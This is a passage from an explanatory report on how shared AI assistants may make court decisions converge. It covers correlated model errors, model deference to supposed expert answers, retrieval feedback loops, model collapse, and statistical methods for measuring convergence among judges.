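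At least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The models worked without internet access, and a few questions depended on documents or recent rulings they had not seen, which would make them fail together. How alike two models' answers were depended less on developer than on ability. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer.

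Two studies calculated the effective number of models directly. Kohli asked nine models whether one statement followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI-written responses.

| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
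| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those six and five smaller open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. A lawyer who treated the nine models' agreement as independent confirmation would be far too confident in the answer.

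Using models from different companies barely reduced the overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models and found correlations of 0.46 across companies and 0.53 within them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.38 across and 0.40 within on a harder set. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

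Chen also tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so a court that relied on those correlations might underestimate how often every system would miss the same point, an error that a vote among the systems could not correct.

Combining strong models with weaker ones restores some independence. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, as the last row of the table shows. But independence helps little if the added models are often wrong. On the questions in the table, the mixed panel of eleven voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

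*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a fair objection to such figures. Some questions are hard for everyone, so models can fail together without having influenced one another or learned from the same material. Whether models agree too much depends on what one compares them with. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and it explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent voters, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Kohli also estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters on the same tasks. That comparison favours the people, because the majority opinion of the same 100 people defined the right answers.

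When two advisers are both wrong, the reason makes little difference to someone relying on the second opinion. But it does affect the remedy, since changing suppliers will not make the question easier if its difficulty caused both errors.

There is little sign that models' errors are becoming more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and Kohli reports its result as 60% on some tests. The Colombian figure is higher, but the questions and models were different, so the two figures don't establish a trend. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models were more accurate than the smaller ones but shared more of their errors, which suggests that models' errors may not become more independent as accuracy improves.

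*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) offers a hint of change, though in models' habits rather than their mistakes. Parikh asked 105 models to name one example from each of many categories. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people in an American study. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Across successive releases, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families moved closer to the common answers. Several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved away from them. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese, while most models named cheddar, but its successor, Fable 5.1, moved most of the way back to the common answers. Claude Opus 5 had also moved away, yet it was one of the three models whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, so unusual favourites evidently don't guarantee unusual mistakes.

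### An AI that already knows the first opinion

A person and an AI may make a better pair than two AIs because they can err in different directions, as the radiologists and the software did in the fracture study. But the AI has to form its opinion without knowing the person's. The hybrid confirmation tree depends on this, because a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree.

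In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and sometimes told them how other people or AIs had supposedly answered. Those answers were right half the time. Without them, the models got 4–12% of the reading and reasoning questions wrong. When nine experts had supposedly all given the wrong answer, the models repeated it in 37% of reading questions, 39% of reasoning questions and 64% of moral judgments. When the same wrong answer supposedly came from nine other AIs, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%.

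A judge who asks an AI whether a draft ruling is correct is in a similar position to those experts, so the AI may agree partly because it defers to the draft. The four models were small or older, and newer systems may defer less. The experiment also gave the models only a bare answer, whereas a draft ruling includes reasons that an AI could examine and criticise.

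## Agreement, appeals and precedent as feedback on quality

Courts can seldom check their decisions against a known right answer, so they look at how often judges agree, how often losing parties appeal and win, and how many people complain. Agreement is evidence of quality only if the judges did not get their answers from the same source. An appeal succeeds only if the higher court notices a fault that the first judge missed, and few people complain unless a lawyer or another expert tells them that the decision looks wrong. If the judge, the lawyer and the higher court all consult the same AI assistant, agreement can rise and appeals and complaints can fall even if the decisions get no better.

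### Disagreement as a floor under error

A gap between judges' grant rates, like the one in the Miami asylum court, can show that some decisions are wrong. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows how to calculate the minimum error rate even if nobody agrees about what the law requires in any particular case. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned comparable cases, and one grants 60% of claims while the other grants 40%. If both decided the same 100 cases, they would disagree about at least 20. If every case has one right answer, one judge would be wrong in each disagreement, so there would be at least 20 errors in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 10%.

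The argument extends to any number of judges. If the law requires a grant in a share *m* of cases, a judge who grants a share *p* must be wrong in at least |*p* − *m*| of them. Nobody knows *m*, but the average gap is smallest when *m* is the median grant rate. For judges with equal caseloads, therefore:

minimum error rate = average of |p − median grant rate|

In one of Fischman's examples, seven judges grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. The median is 30%, and the judges' distances from it add up to 90 percentage points. If each claim has one right answer, at least 90 ÷ 7, or 12.9%, of the decisions must be wrong. Fischman also examined 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ran from 2% to 89%. On the same assumption, at least 20% of those decisions must have been wrong.

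Some claims may not have had a right answer. If the law left 20% of them open, the minimum error rate falls to 10%. For no New York judge to have ever made a mistake, the law would have to have left at least 84% of the claims open. Grant rates cannot show how much error there was or how many claims the law left open, but they do rule out both being small.

If an AI assistant moves the judges who granted 60% and 40% of claims to 50% each, the minimum error rate implied by the difference between them falls to zero, whether they make fewer errors or more. Suppose that 50 of every 100 applicants deserve asylum. Before using the assistant, the milder judge granted all 50 of their claims and ten others, and the stricter judge wrongly refused ten, so each made ten errors. With the assistant, both grant the 50 claims it recommends. If all 50 are deserving, neither judge makes any errors. If 15 are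 undeserving, both judges also refuse 15 deserving applicants, so each makes 30 errors, three times as many as before.

The floor can also fall to zero without any increase in agreement, because two judges who each grant half their claims may agree about every case or about none. Fischman gives the example of two Supreme Court justices whose votes are public. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Given those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. The floor therefore reflects differences in overall severity (level noise) but not differences in how judges rank cases (pattern noise), which caused more of the disagreement in the sentencing experiments.

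A court that rewarded agreement for its own sake could even punish improvement. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, errors fall by a third, but the judges now disagree.

### Two explanations for fewer appeals

If appeals fall after a court adopts AI, it could mean that the decisions are better. It could also mean that losing parties find errors harder to spot, because the reasons are better written or because no other judge has recently ruled the opposite way.

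A hypothetical court shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Before AI, it makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Losing parties appeal 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, and the appeals court always reaches the right answer. In the second column, AI halves the number of wrong decisions. In the third, AI prevents no errors, but losing parties appeal only 35% of the wrong decisions.

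| | Before AI | Better decisions | Faults harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Appeals | 150 | 125 | 125 |
| Appeals that succeed | 40% | 24% | 28% |
| Wrong decisions among those nobody appealed | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 65 of 875 (7.4%) |

The number of appeals falls equally in both cases, and the share that succeed falls almost equally. If the appeals judges used the same assistant and missed half the remaining faults, only 14% of appeals would succeed in the third column, and by these measures that court would look better than the one that had really improved.

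In a random sample of 400 decisions that nobody appealed, independent reviewers would expect to find about nine wrong ones if the AI assistant had improved the court and about 30 if it had only hidden the court's faults. The reviewers would have to work without the assistant, or they might repeat its mistakes.

In Pakistan, appeals fell slightly in districts where more judges had JudgeGPT, and Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that resolving cases faster did not reduce quality. However, the appeals they counted went to other judges in the same courts, some of whom may also have had JudgeGPT. Higher court rulings could take several years to appear in the data.

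For their other main evidence about quality, Mehmood and colleagues asked a GPT model to compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the experiment. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. The first group's later opinions contained more AI-generated text, so the model may have been biased towards writing like its own. To partly guard against this, the researchers asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to compare opinions blind. The lawyers agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

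Human reviewers can also be too generous. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, has long had staff lawyers check a random sample of draft decisions before release. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the lawyers look for types of error that the board itself has defined. The board also tracks the outcomes of veterans' appeals to a separate court.

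For more than a decade, the Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that when the board's reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three quarters of the time. Veterans presumably appealed the weaker decisions more often, so this does not mean that three quarters of all decisions were wrong, but the reviewers had approved the ones the court sent back.

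*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the random sampling to test whether the checks did any good. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, veterans appealed checked and unchecked decisions at about the same rate, and the court returned them at about the same rate. The researchers, one of whom, David Ames, had run the review office, blame a conflict of interest, since the agency measured its own accuracy and wanted the figure to be high. No AI was involved. The board's accuracy figure was misleading because the reviewers applied a very forgiving standard, and the court could expose this because it applied its own standard.

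### Expert agreement as an answer key

Developers also use expert agreement to train AI. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposed treating consistent experts as right where outcomes are missing, and tested this with records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome is missing for every call hotline workers decide not to investigate.

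The method first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5%, the method assumes the workers are right and labels the child as not at risk. For the other calls, it learns from what happened after the investigations, mainly whether officials removed the child from home. In the real data, this made little difference to overall performance, partly because the predicted chance was seldom below 5%.

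De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They point out that removal from home is an incomplete measure of danger, because some children at risk can stay with their families if the families get help. Experienced workers may recognise these cases consistently even though the recorded outcomes miss them. Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers had to infer agreement. They estimated how much each worker's past decisions had influenced a given prediction, and treated the workers as consistent if the prediction was confident and did not depend on just one or a few of them. Using this inferred agreement significantly improved the model's precision on dangerous cases that the recorded outcomes had missed.

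An assistant that all the workers followed would undermine that check. Suppose the workers used to investigate 30% of a certain type of call, and the assistant advises dismissing all of these calls. If they now investigate only 3%, the calls fall below the 5% threshold and the 2018 method labels all those children as safe. The later check would not catch the problem, because the dismissals would come from many different workers. The 2018 method would also rely on agreement for more calls, even though that agreement would be less trustworthy.

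De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the method would treat demographic groups differently, though they do not consider this check conclusive. It would miss a shared error that affected all groups equally.

Training only on outcomes, without expert decisions, has its own problems. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues argue in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) that recorded outcomes are often poor proxies for what experts care about. One well-known system used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the system could rank healthier white patients ahead of them. Where outcomes are this misleading, independent agreement among doctors would be valuable. The paper's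 framework separates a person's judgment from an algorithm's prediction. Decisions made before an algorithm was introduced can reflect only the person's judgment, so developers who know when each expert began using AI could still learn from the earlier decisions.

The same issue affects the tests developers use to measure AI accuracy. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) predicts that AI will help write more of the answer keys for medical AI tests because doctors' time is scarce. If a key contains an AI's mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will score better on that question than a doctor who answers correctly.

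### When AI-shaped rulings become sources

Judges have always learned from earlier judgments, including mistaken ones. Now an AI tool that influenced one ruling may also find that ruling for the next judge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a system's later training data depend on decisions people made with its earlier predictions.

Part of this loop already exists in Pakistan, where JudgeGPT searches past judgments and helps judges write new ones. But its collection ends in 2024 and includes many higher-court opinions, and Pakistan's trial-court judgments are not systematically available in digital form. Most opinions that trial judges write with JudgeGPT therefore probably never reach later users. The loop would be easier to complete in a country that publishes its trial judgments online, or once appeals judges begin drafting with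 AI.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when an AI system keeps finding its own writing. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up documents before it answers. In one version of the simulation, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. Druck and Smith turned one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and repeated the process. When they asked who the best current streamers were on the video site Twitch, the ten answers differed at first, but after five rounds all ten named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half the original answers was now in every one, and another who had appeared often was gone.

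In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the models ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This happened only when the researchers added AI-written articles. One such article could be enough to start the process, because the models cited their own writing more often than other pages, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. When they ran the Twitch question nine separate times, different streamers remained in the answers. If the same thing happened with legal arguments, chance might determine which one every judge ended up reading.

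The simulations exaggerate the danger for courts in some ways. No new human articles appeared while they ran, and the questions had no single right answer. Lawyers also have a reason to look for older cases that a search tool ranks low, and a higher court can overrule a bad precedent. Outside the law, one condition for the loop already exists, since Druck and Smith found in earlier work that about as many new online articles now come from AI as from people. No one knows how many court rulings reflect AI advice or how often search tools return those rulings.

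### Model collapse and the need for fresh human work

When developers train each new model on the previous model's output, the models tend to lose rare information first. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens partly by chance. If something appears once in 10,000 sentences, a sample of 5,000 will often miss it, and a model trained on that sample cannot pass it on.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured how much new human writing prevents the loss. One experiment trained a simple word-prediction model on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used a small language model already trained on a large amount of text, and reset it to that starting point before each new round of training. The table shows how many of the original training text's rare words remained at the end.

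| New human text in each generation | Simple model, after 12 generations | Pretrained model, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Even a little human text made a large difference. When Le kept every earlier text in the training data, the simple model's data lost no rare words. This agrees with earlier research by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

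Le describes the process with a formula. Let φ be the chance that new human text supplies a given fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* the chance that it stops being true between generations. The next generation has the fact if human text supplies it, or if the previous generation had it, copying preserved it and it is still true. The share of true facts that the models retain eventually settles at:

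φ ÷ (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

If φ is 0.4 and σ is 0.8, the models retain about 77% of facts in a world that never changes. If one fact in ten changes each generation, the share falls to about 70%, and the models give outdated answers for some of the rest. If φ is zero, the models eventually retain nothing.

The main reassurance for courts is that they keep their old judgments, so a developer who trains on the whole archive will not lose the rare arguments of 1980. The archive helps much less with a statute passed last year, because every ruling on it may come from a judge who used AI. Rulings made without AI therefore matter most where the law is new.

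He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained models on real clinical text and then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, the radiology reports in their sample never mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. The rate of false reassurance, where a report sounds comforting but misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%. Common quality measures could be misleading. In notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled while the terms doctors use to classify the disease fell by 78.5%. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved the variety, but producing more AI-written text did not.

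By 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work, so some AI-written text is already entering patients' records. But the loss of rare diagnoses appeared only in the experiment, where no new human notes arrived after the first generation, and hospitals are not close to that extreme.

### Who will write the new material

The remedy of adding fresh human work assumes that people will keep producing it. Le questions this using Rogers' paradox, an old result about social learning. Suppose that investigating a question oneself always works but takes effort worth 20% of the answer's value. People will ask a model instead as long as it is right more than 80% of the time. As fewer people investigate, the model has less to learn from, and its accuracy falls until asking it is no better than investigating. Some people then go back to investigating, but people are on average no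 better off than before the model existed. Users can sometimes avoid this outcome by checking the model's answers.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a more severe outcome. A judge who works through a hard case learns something about that case and adds a little to what everyone knows about the law. AI can replace what the judge learns about the case without adding to that shared knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives a simplified version, in which shared knowledge fades at rate δ and grows by λ for each unit of effort *e*, so it settles at λ*e*/δ. If people halve their effort, shared knowledge eventually halves too. With less shared knowledge, effort becomes less worthwhile, so people may cut it again. If they respond strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge can disappear.

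In this model, AI-generated data would make the collapse less severe but would not prevent the same basic problem unless it could fully replace human learning. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes an earlier meaning of knowledge collapse, from work by Peterson, as a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. That is closer to what would happen if every judge read the same few precedents, and it could happen even if they worked as hard as before.

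Kallel and El Louadi do not regard collapse as inevitable. The model depends on how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. Professional norms and formal duties can keep people working. Judges, for example, usually have to give reasons for their decisions. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, from which everybody learns more.

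The clearest real-world sign is in programming. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on the public help site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of this reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites. Outsiders would still be largely unable to learn from it.

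The speed of the feedback loop may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from one another and from an AI trained on their opinions. If the AI updates too quickly, it trains mostly on opinions it has already shaped, and no fixed way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different communities. Slower updating makes improvement possible. Several specialised systems, each trained on people who know a particular subject, do better than a single system for everyone. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has tested them on a court's research tools.

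In the trial in Pakistan, about three months after the training, judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as many hours a week on legal research as judges without it. Their districts also resolved more cases, so each case may have received slightly less research.

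## How to detect and measure convergence caused by AI

Appeals and agreement among judges can't show whether a shared assistant has improved a court's decisions or only made them more alike, so the court has to measure convergence directly and work out what caused it. Judges can converge in the results they reach, the reasons they give, the words they use and how often they openly disagree. These don't always change together. For example, judges who adopt the same template will write alike but may decide differently, and judges who read the same AI summary may reach the same result in their own words.

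### Results

The most informative test gives several judges the same cases. A variance-components model then splits each decision into parts:

sentence = overall average + case + judge + (judge × case) + residual

Suppose two judges each sentence the same two defendants, with these results in years.

| | Defendant 1 | Defendant 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 12 | 8 |
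| Defendant's average | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The judges' averages are each two years from the overall average of six, so the judge component is 2² = 4. The defendants' averages are each three years from it, so the case component is 3² = 9. Based on these averages alone, Judge A would have given the first defendant 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 year. The actual sentence was two years. The other three sentences also differ by one year from those calculated this way, so the judge × case component is 1² = 1. The components add up to 14, which is the variance of the four sentences.

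The judge component is level noise squared, and the judge × case component is pattern noise squared. The residual is occasion noise. Separating it from pattern noise requires judges to decide some cases again after they have forgotten their first answers.

The case component matters too. If an assistant led both judges to give every defendant six years, all the noise would disappear, but only because the judges had stopped distinguishing between defendants. When convergence is useful, noise shrinks and the case component stays about the same size.

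In ordinary court records each case goes to one judge, so researchers can estimate only the judge component, and only if the court assigns cases at random. They also have to allow for chance. If each judge hears 100 cases and imprisons about half the defendants, chance alone produces a standard deviation of five percentage points between judges' imprisonment rates. A real spread of 10 points would appear in the records as 11.2, and a real spread of 6.7 as 8.3. A fall of a third would look like a fall of a quarter. The correction is simple:

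real variance ≈ observed variance − p(1 − p)/n

Here *p* is the average imprisonment rate and *n* is the number of cases per judge.

Published opinions are a worse source than a court's full records because, as Posner and Saran point out, the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without one. If AI changed which cases settle, published rulings could become more alike even if no judge had changed how they decide cases.

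Variance can also fail to show convergence. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) distinguishes variance from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is, and from diversity of meaning. Suppose ten judges give sentences of one, two, three and so on up to ten years. Five then start using an AI system that leads them all to 2.5 years, and the other five start using one that leads them all to 8.5. The variance rises from 8.25 to 9, but the judges give two different answers instead of ten. A court should therefore look at the whole distribution as well as its variance.

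### Why kappa can mislead

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually report kappa, but its value depends heavily on how common a "yes" is. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, using data from 401,682 women in the English breast screening programme. Two readers independently examined each woman's X-rays and decided whether to call her back for more tests.

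| | First screening | Later screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86,287 | 315,395 |
| Average share each reader called back | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Readers agreed | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At later screenings, readers could compare the new images with old ones, and they disagreed less than half as often. Kappa did not change, because chance agreement had also become more likely. Kappa can even fall when readers are just as accurate as before. Two readers who each catch 90% of cancers and wrongly call back 5% of healthy women, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.72 if half the women have cancer and 0.41 if one in twenty does.

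Quinn and colleagues recommend percentage agreement, or two adjusted measures that depend less on how common the finding is. One of these, PABAK, is twice the agreement rate minus one. These measures have the opposite weakness and can be high simply because a finding is rare. Two asylum judges who each grant 6% of claims, for unrelated reasons, will agree on 89% of them and have a PABAK of 0.77. If each granted half, they would agree on 50% and have a PABAK of zero. American immigration courts now deny nearly all asylum claims for reasons unconnected with AI, so a court relying on percentage agreement would find a great deal of convergence. It is safer to publish the counts (both yes, both no, and each kind of split) and to compare periods with similar grant rates.

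### Reasons

A reader commenting on the Slaw column suggested tracking whether judges cite a shrinking pool of authorities. One measure is the effective number of authorities, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each authority's share of all citations. If judges spread their citations evenly over 20 precedents, the effective number is 20. If half the citations go to one precedent and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19, it falls to about four. Small samples look more concentrated than large ones, so the comparison should use the same number of citations from each period. It should also focus on citations that judges choose freely, such as rulings from other regions, because judges have to cite a new binding precedent whether or not they use AI.

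Judges can cite the same cases for different propositions, so the arguments need a measure of their own. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, developed one for essays in public debates. A language model extracts each essay's main argument and labels every pair of arguments in the same debate by how much they overlap. An argument is unique if it has no substantial overlap with any other in its group. Since an argument is more likely to have a match in a bigger group, Kim and colleagues calculate the share that would be unique in a sample of fixed size *m*:

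unique rate = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d* is the number that match a given argument, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose nine judges decide the same question, two for the same main reason and seven for reasons of their own. In a sample of five arguments, each of the seven without a match is certain to be unique. Each of the two matching arguments has a 50% chance, because half of the samples that include it also include its match. The unique rate is (7 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 9, or 89%.

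In 195 *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of those from five language models. In longer *Boston Review* essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Asking the models for varied answers helped, but even together the five recovered only 67.8% of the arguments that a single person had made, compared with 98.1% of those that several people had made. The model used to label the arguments seems reliable enough for this purpose. On 100 pairs that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether the two arguments substantially overlapped.

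The gap probably exaggerates what would happen in a court. Editors had invited the human writers, presumably to get a range of views, and Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument. No judge or other human writer used AI in the study. Researchers could still apply the measure to judges' opinions on the same legal question before and after a court adopts an AI assistant.

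### Wording

To measure similarity of wording, researchers can convert opinions into numbers that represent their content and compare opinions by different judges in the same type of case. Researchers also need to account for format, because identical headings make two opinions look alike whatever their content. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creativity tests were more similar to one another than people's answers were, even after they controlled for the structure of the response.

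Researchers can also separate wording from content. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a document into an outline that briefly describes each part's content and what the part does, such as describing an event or evaluating it. If the wording of a court's opinions became more alike but their outlines did not, the judges would probably be sharing a style rather than reasons. Researchers should compare outlines only with other outlines, because the model that writes them gives them all a similar style.

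### Dissents and conflicts between courts

The yearly number of circuit splits could fall simply because courts faced fewer new questions. A better measure is the share of new questions on which courts disagree, which was 35% in Taboni's data. The equivalent for dissents is the share of panel decisions with a dissent, compared between panels with a similar political mix.

Changes in these rates take a long time to detect. If the courts of appeals took up 30 new questions a year, a study would need about 325 questions from before AI and 325 from after it, or eleven years of each, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the conflict rate from 35% to 25%. For the same chance of detecting a fall in dissents from 4% of decisions to 3%, it would need about 5,300 decisions from each period. Judges would have been using AI for years by the time either rate had clearly fallen, so a court that wants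 an early warning should look at results and reasons first.

### How to show that AI is the cause

A fall in any of these measures shows convergence but not its cause. The strongest evidence would come from giving an assistant to randomly chosen judges and comparing the spread of their decisions with the spread among the other judges. A court that doesn't want to withhold the tool from anyone permanently can give it to half the judges this year and the other half next year. The judges' earlier records show whether the two groups already differed.

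The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan assigned access at random, and the opinions its researchers collected may already be enough to test whether judges with the tool became more alike in their writing or citations.

When a study gives the court's tool to judges at random, those without it may still use ChatGPT at home, or read and follow rulings by colleagues who have it. Both would make the two groups more similar and hide part of the effect. Giving the tool to whole courthouses at random would reduce the influence of colleagues' rulings, but the study would need many courthouses.

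Where nobody controls who gets the tool, researchers have to rule out other explanations.

| Other cause | What it does | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| New binding precedent or guideline | Moves all judges towards one answer from a known date | Study case types that the new rule does not cover |
| Templates | Make wording alike, and sometimes reasons | Remove the template's text before comparing opinions |
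| Turnover | Changes which judges are in the comparison | Follow only judges who served throughout |
| Case mix | Makes agreement rise when cases become easier or more one-sided | Compare matched cases, or give judges identical files |
| Litigants' use of AI | Puts similar arguments in front of every judge | Measure whether the filings have also become more alike |

None of these checks is enough by itself. For example, following only the immigration judges who served from 2021 to 2026 would remove the effect of turnover, but three quarters of those judges had also become stricter, apparently for reasons unrelated to AI.

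### Moving towards the truth or towards the model

If AI makes judges agree more, that may be because it corrected their mistakes. Researchers can check this by looking at cases where the AI is wrong, since a judge who learns from the AI and a judge who copies it give the same answer when it is right. Judges who move towards the AI's wrong answers are showing deference, because better judgment would move them away from those answers.

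This requires a right answer that does not come from the AI. In medicine, surgery or later tests can often provide one. There are fewer options in law, but researchers can use questions that a higher court later settled, contracts in which they have hidden a term the parties wrote down, or test files on which outside experts agreed without using AI.

Forecasting is a convenient place to try the test because the right answers eventually become known. Spiro used Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events into a community forecast. The study covers 568 yes-or-no questions that closed between 2019 and 2025, each with at least 20 forecasters. In 2025 Spiro asked three 2024-era models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the same events.

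The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, ranging from 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs. Some models had probably seen the outcomes in their training data, but the average correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 most suspicious questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were 0.161 to 0.183, about twice the community's 0.084, so people who copied these models would generally have made the community forecast worse.

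To find out whether people had copied them, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, the study compares the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, using this regression:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

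The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The truth term, *b*, measures how far the community moved towards the outcome, and the model term, *c*, measures any further movement towards the models.

Without the truth term, the community seemed to have followed the models, since its changes correlated at 0.20 with the direction of the models' forecasts (p = 0.007). With both terms in the regression, the coefficient on the truth term was 0.061 and clearly different from zero, while the coefficient on the model term was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025 (p = 0.36). If the community had forecast 40% for an event that happened, and the models had forecast 70%, the community would have been 60 points below the outcome and 30 points below the models. The truth term would then account for a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the community's forecast (0.061 × 60), and the model term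 for 0.7 (0.023 × 30).

Spiro also found no fall in variance after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.94), but this is weak evidence about convergence. Spiro used a single community forecast for each question, so the test measured how much those forecasts varied between questions, not how much individual forecasters disagreed on the same question. Forecasters' predictions could have become much more alike without changing that variance.

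The study was also too small to detect a weak influence. If the true model term were 0.023, a study this size would find it significant only about 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions, but extrapolating from the study's standard error gives about 1,300. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are compatible with both no influence and the community moving 7% of the way towards the models. They do rule out a shift of a third of the way or more.

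Timing also limits the result, because the later forecasts date from early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared and before any of the three models in the study existed. Forecasters might have consulted an older model that made similar mistakes, but few had had time to form the habit. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a community median hardly moves if only a minority copies an AI. The study is good evidence that AI had not noticeably distorted expert forecasts by early 2023, but weak evidence about later forecasts.

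Spiro's last analysis compared the models' typical errors in five subject areas with the community's. Before ChatGPT, the two correlated at 0.87. In technology, for example, people and models both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people had absorbed the models' errors. But the later period had only 60 questions, and a change that large could easily have happened by chance (p = 0.92). The earlier correlation is only borderline significant, but it suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people. A person who makes the same mistake as a model has therefore not necessarily copied it. To detect copying, a court would need to know which mistakes its judges made before they had the tool.

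### What AI-text detectors can show

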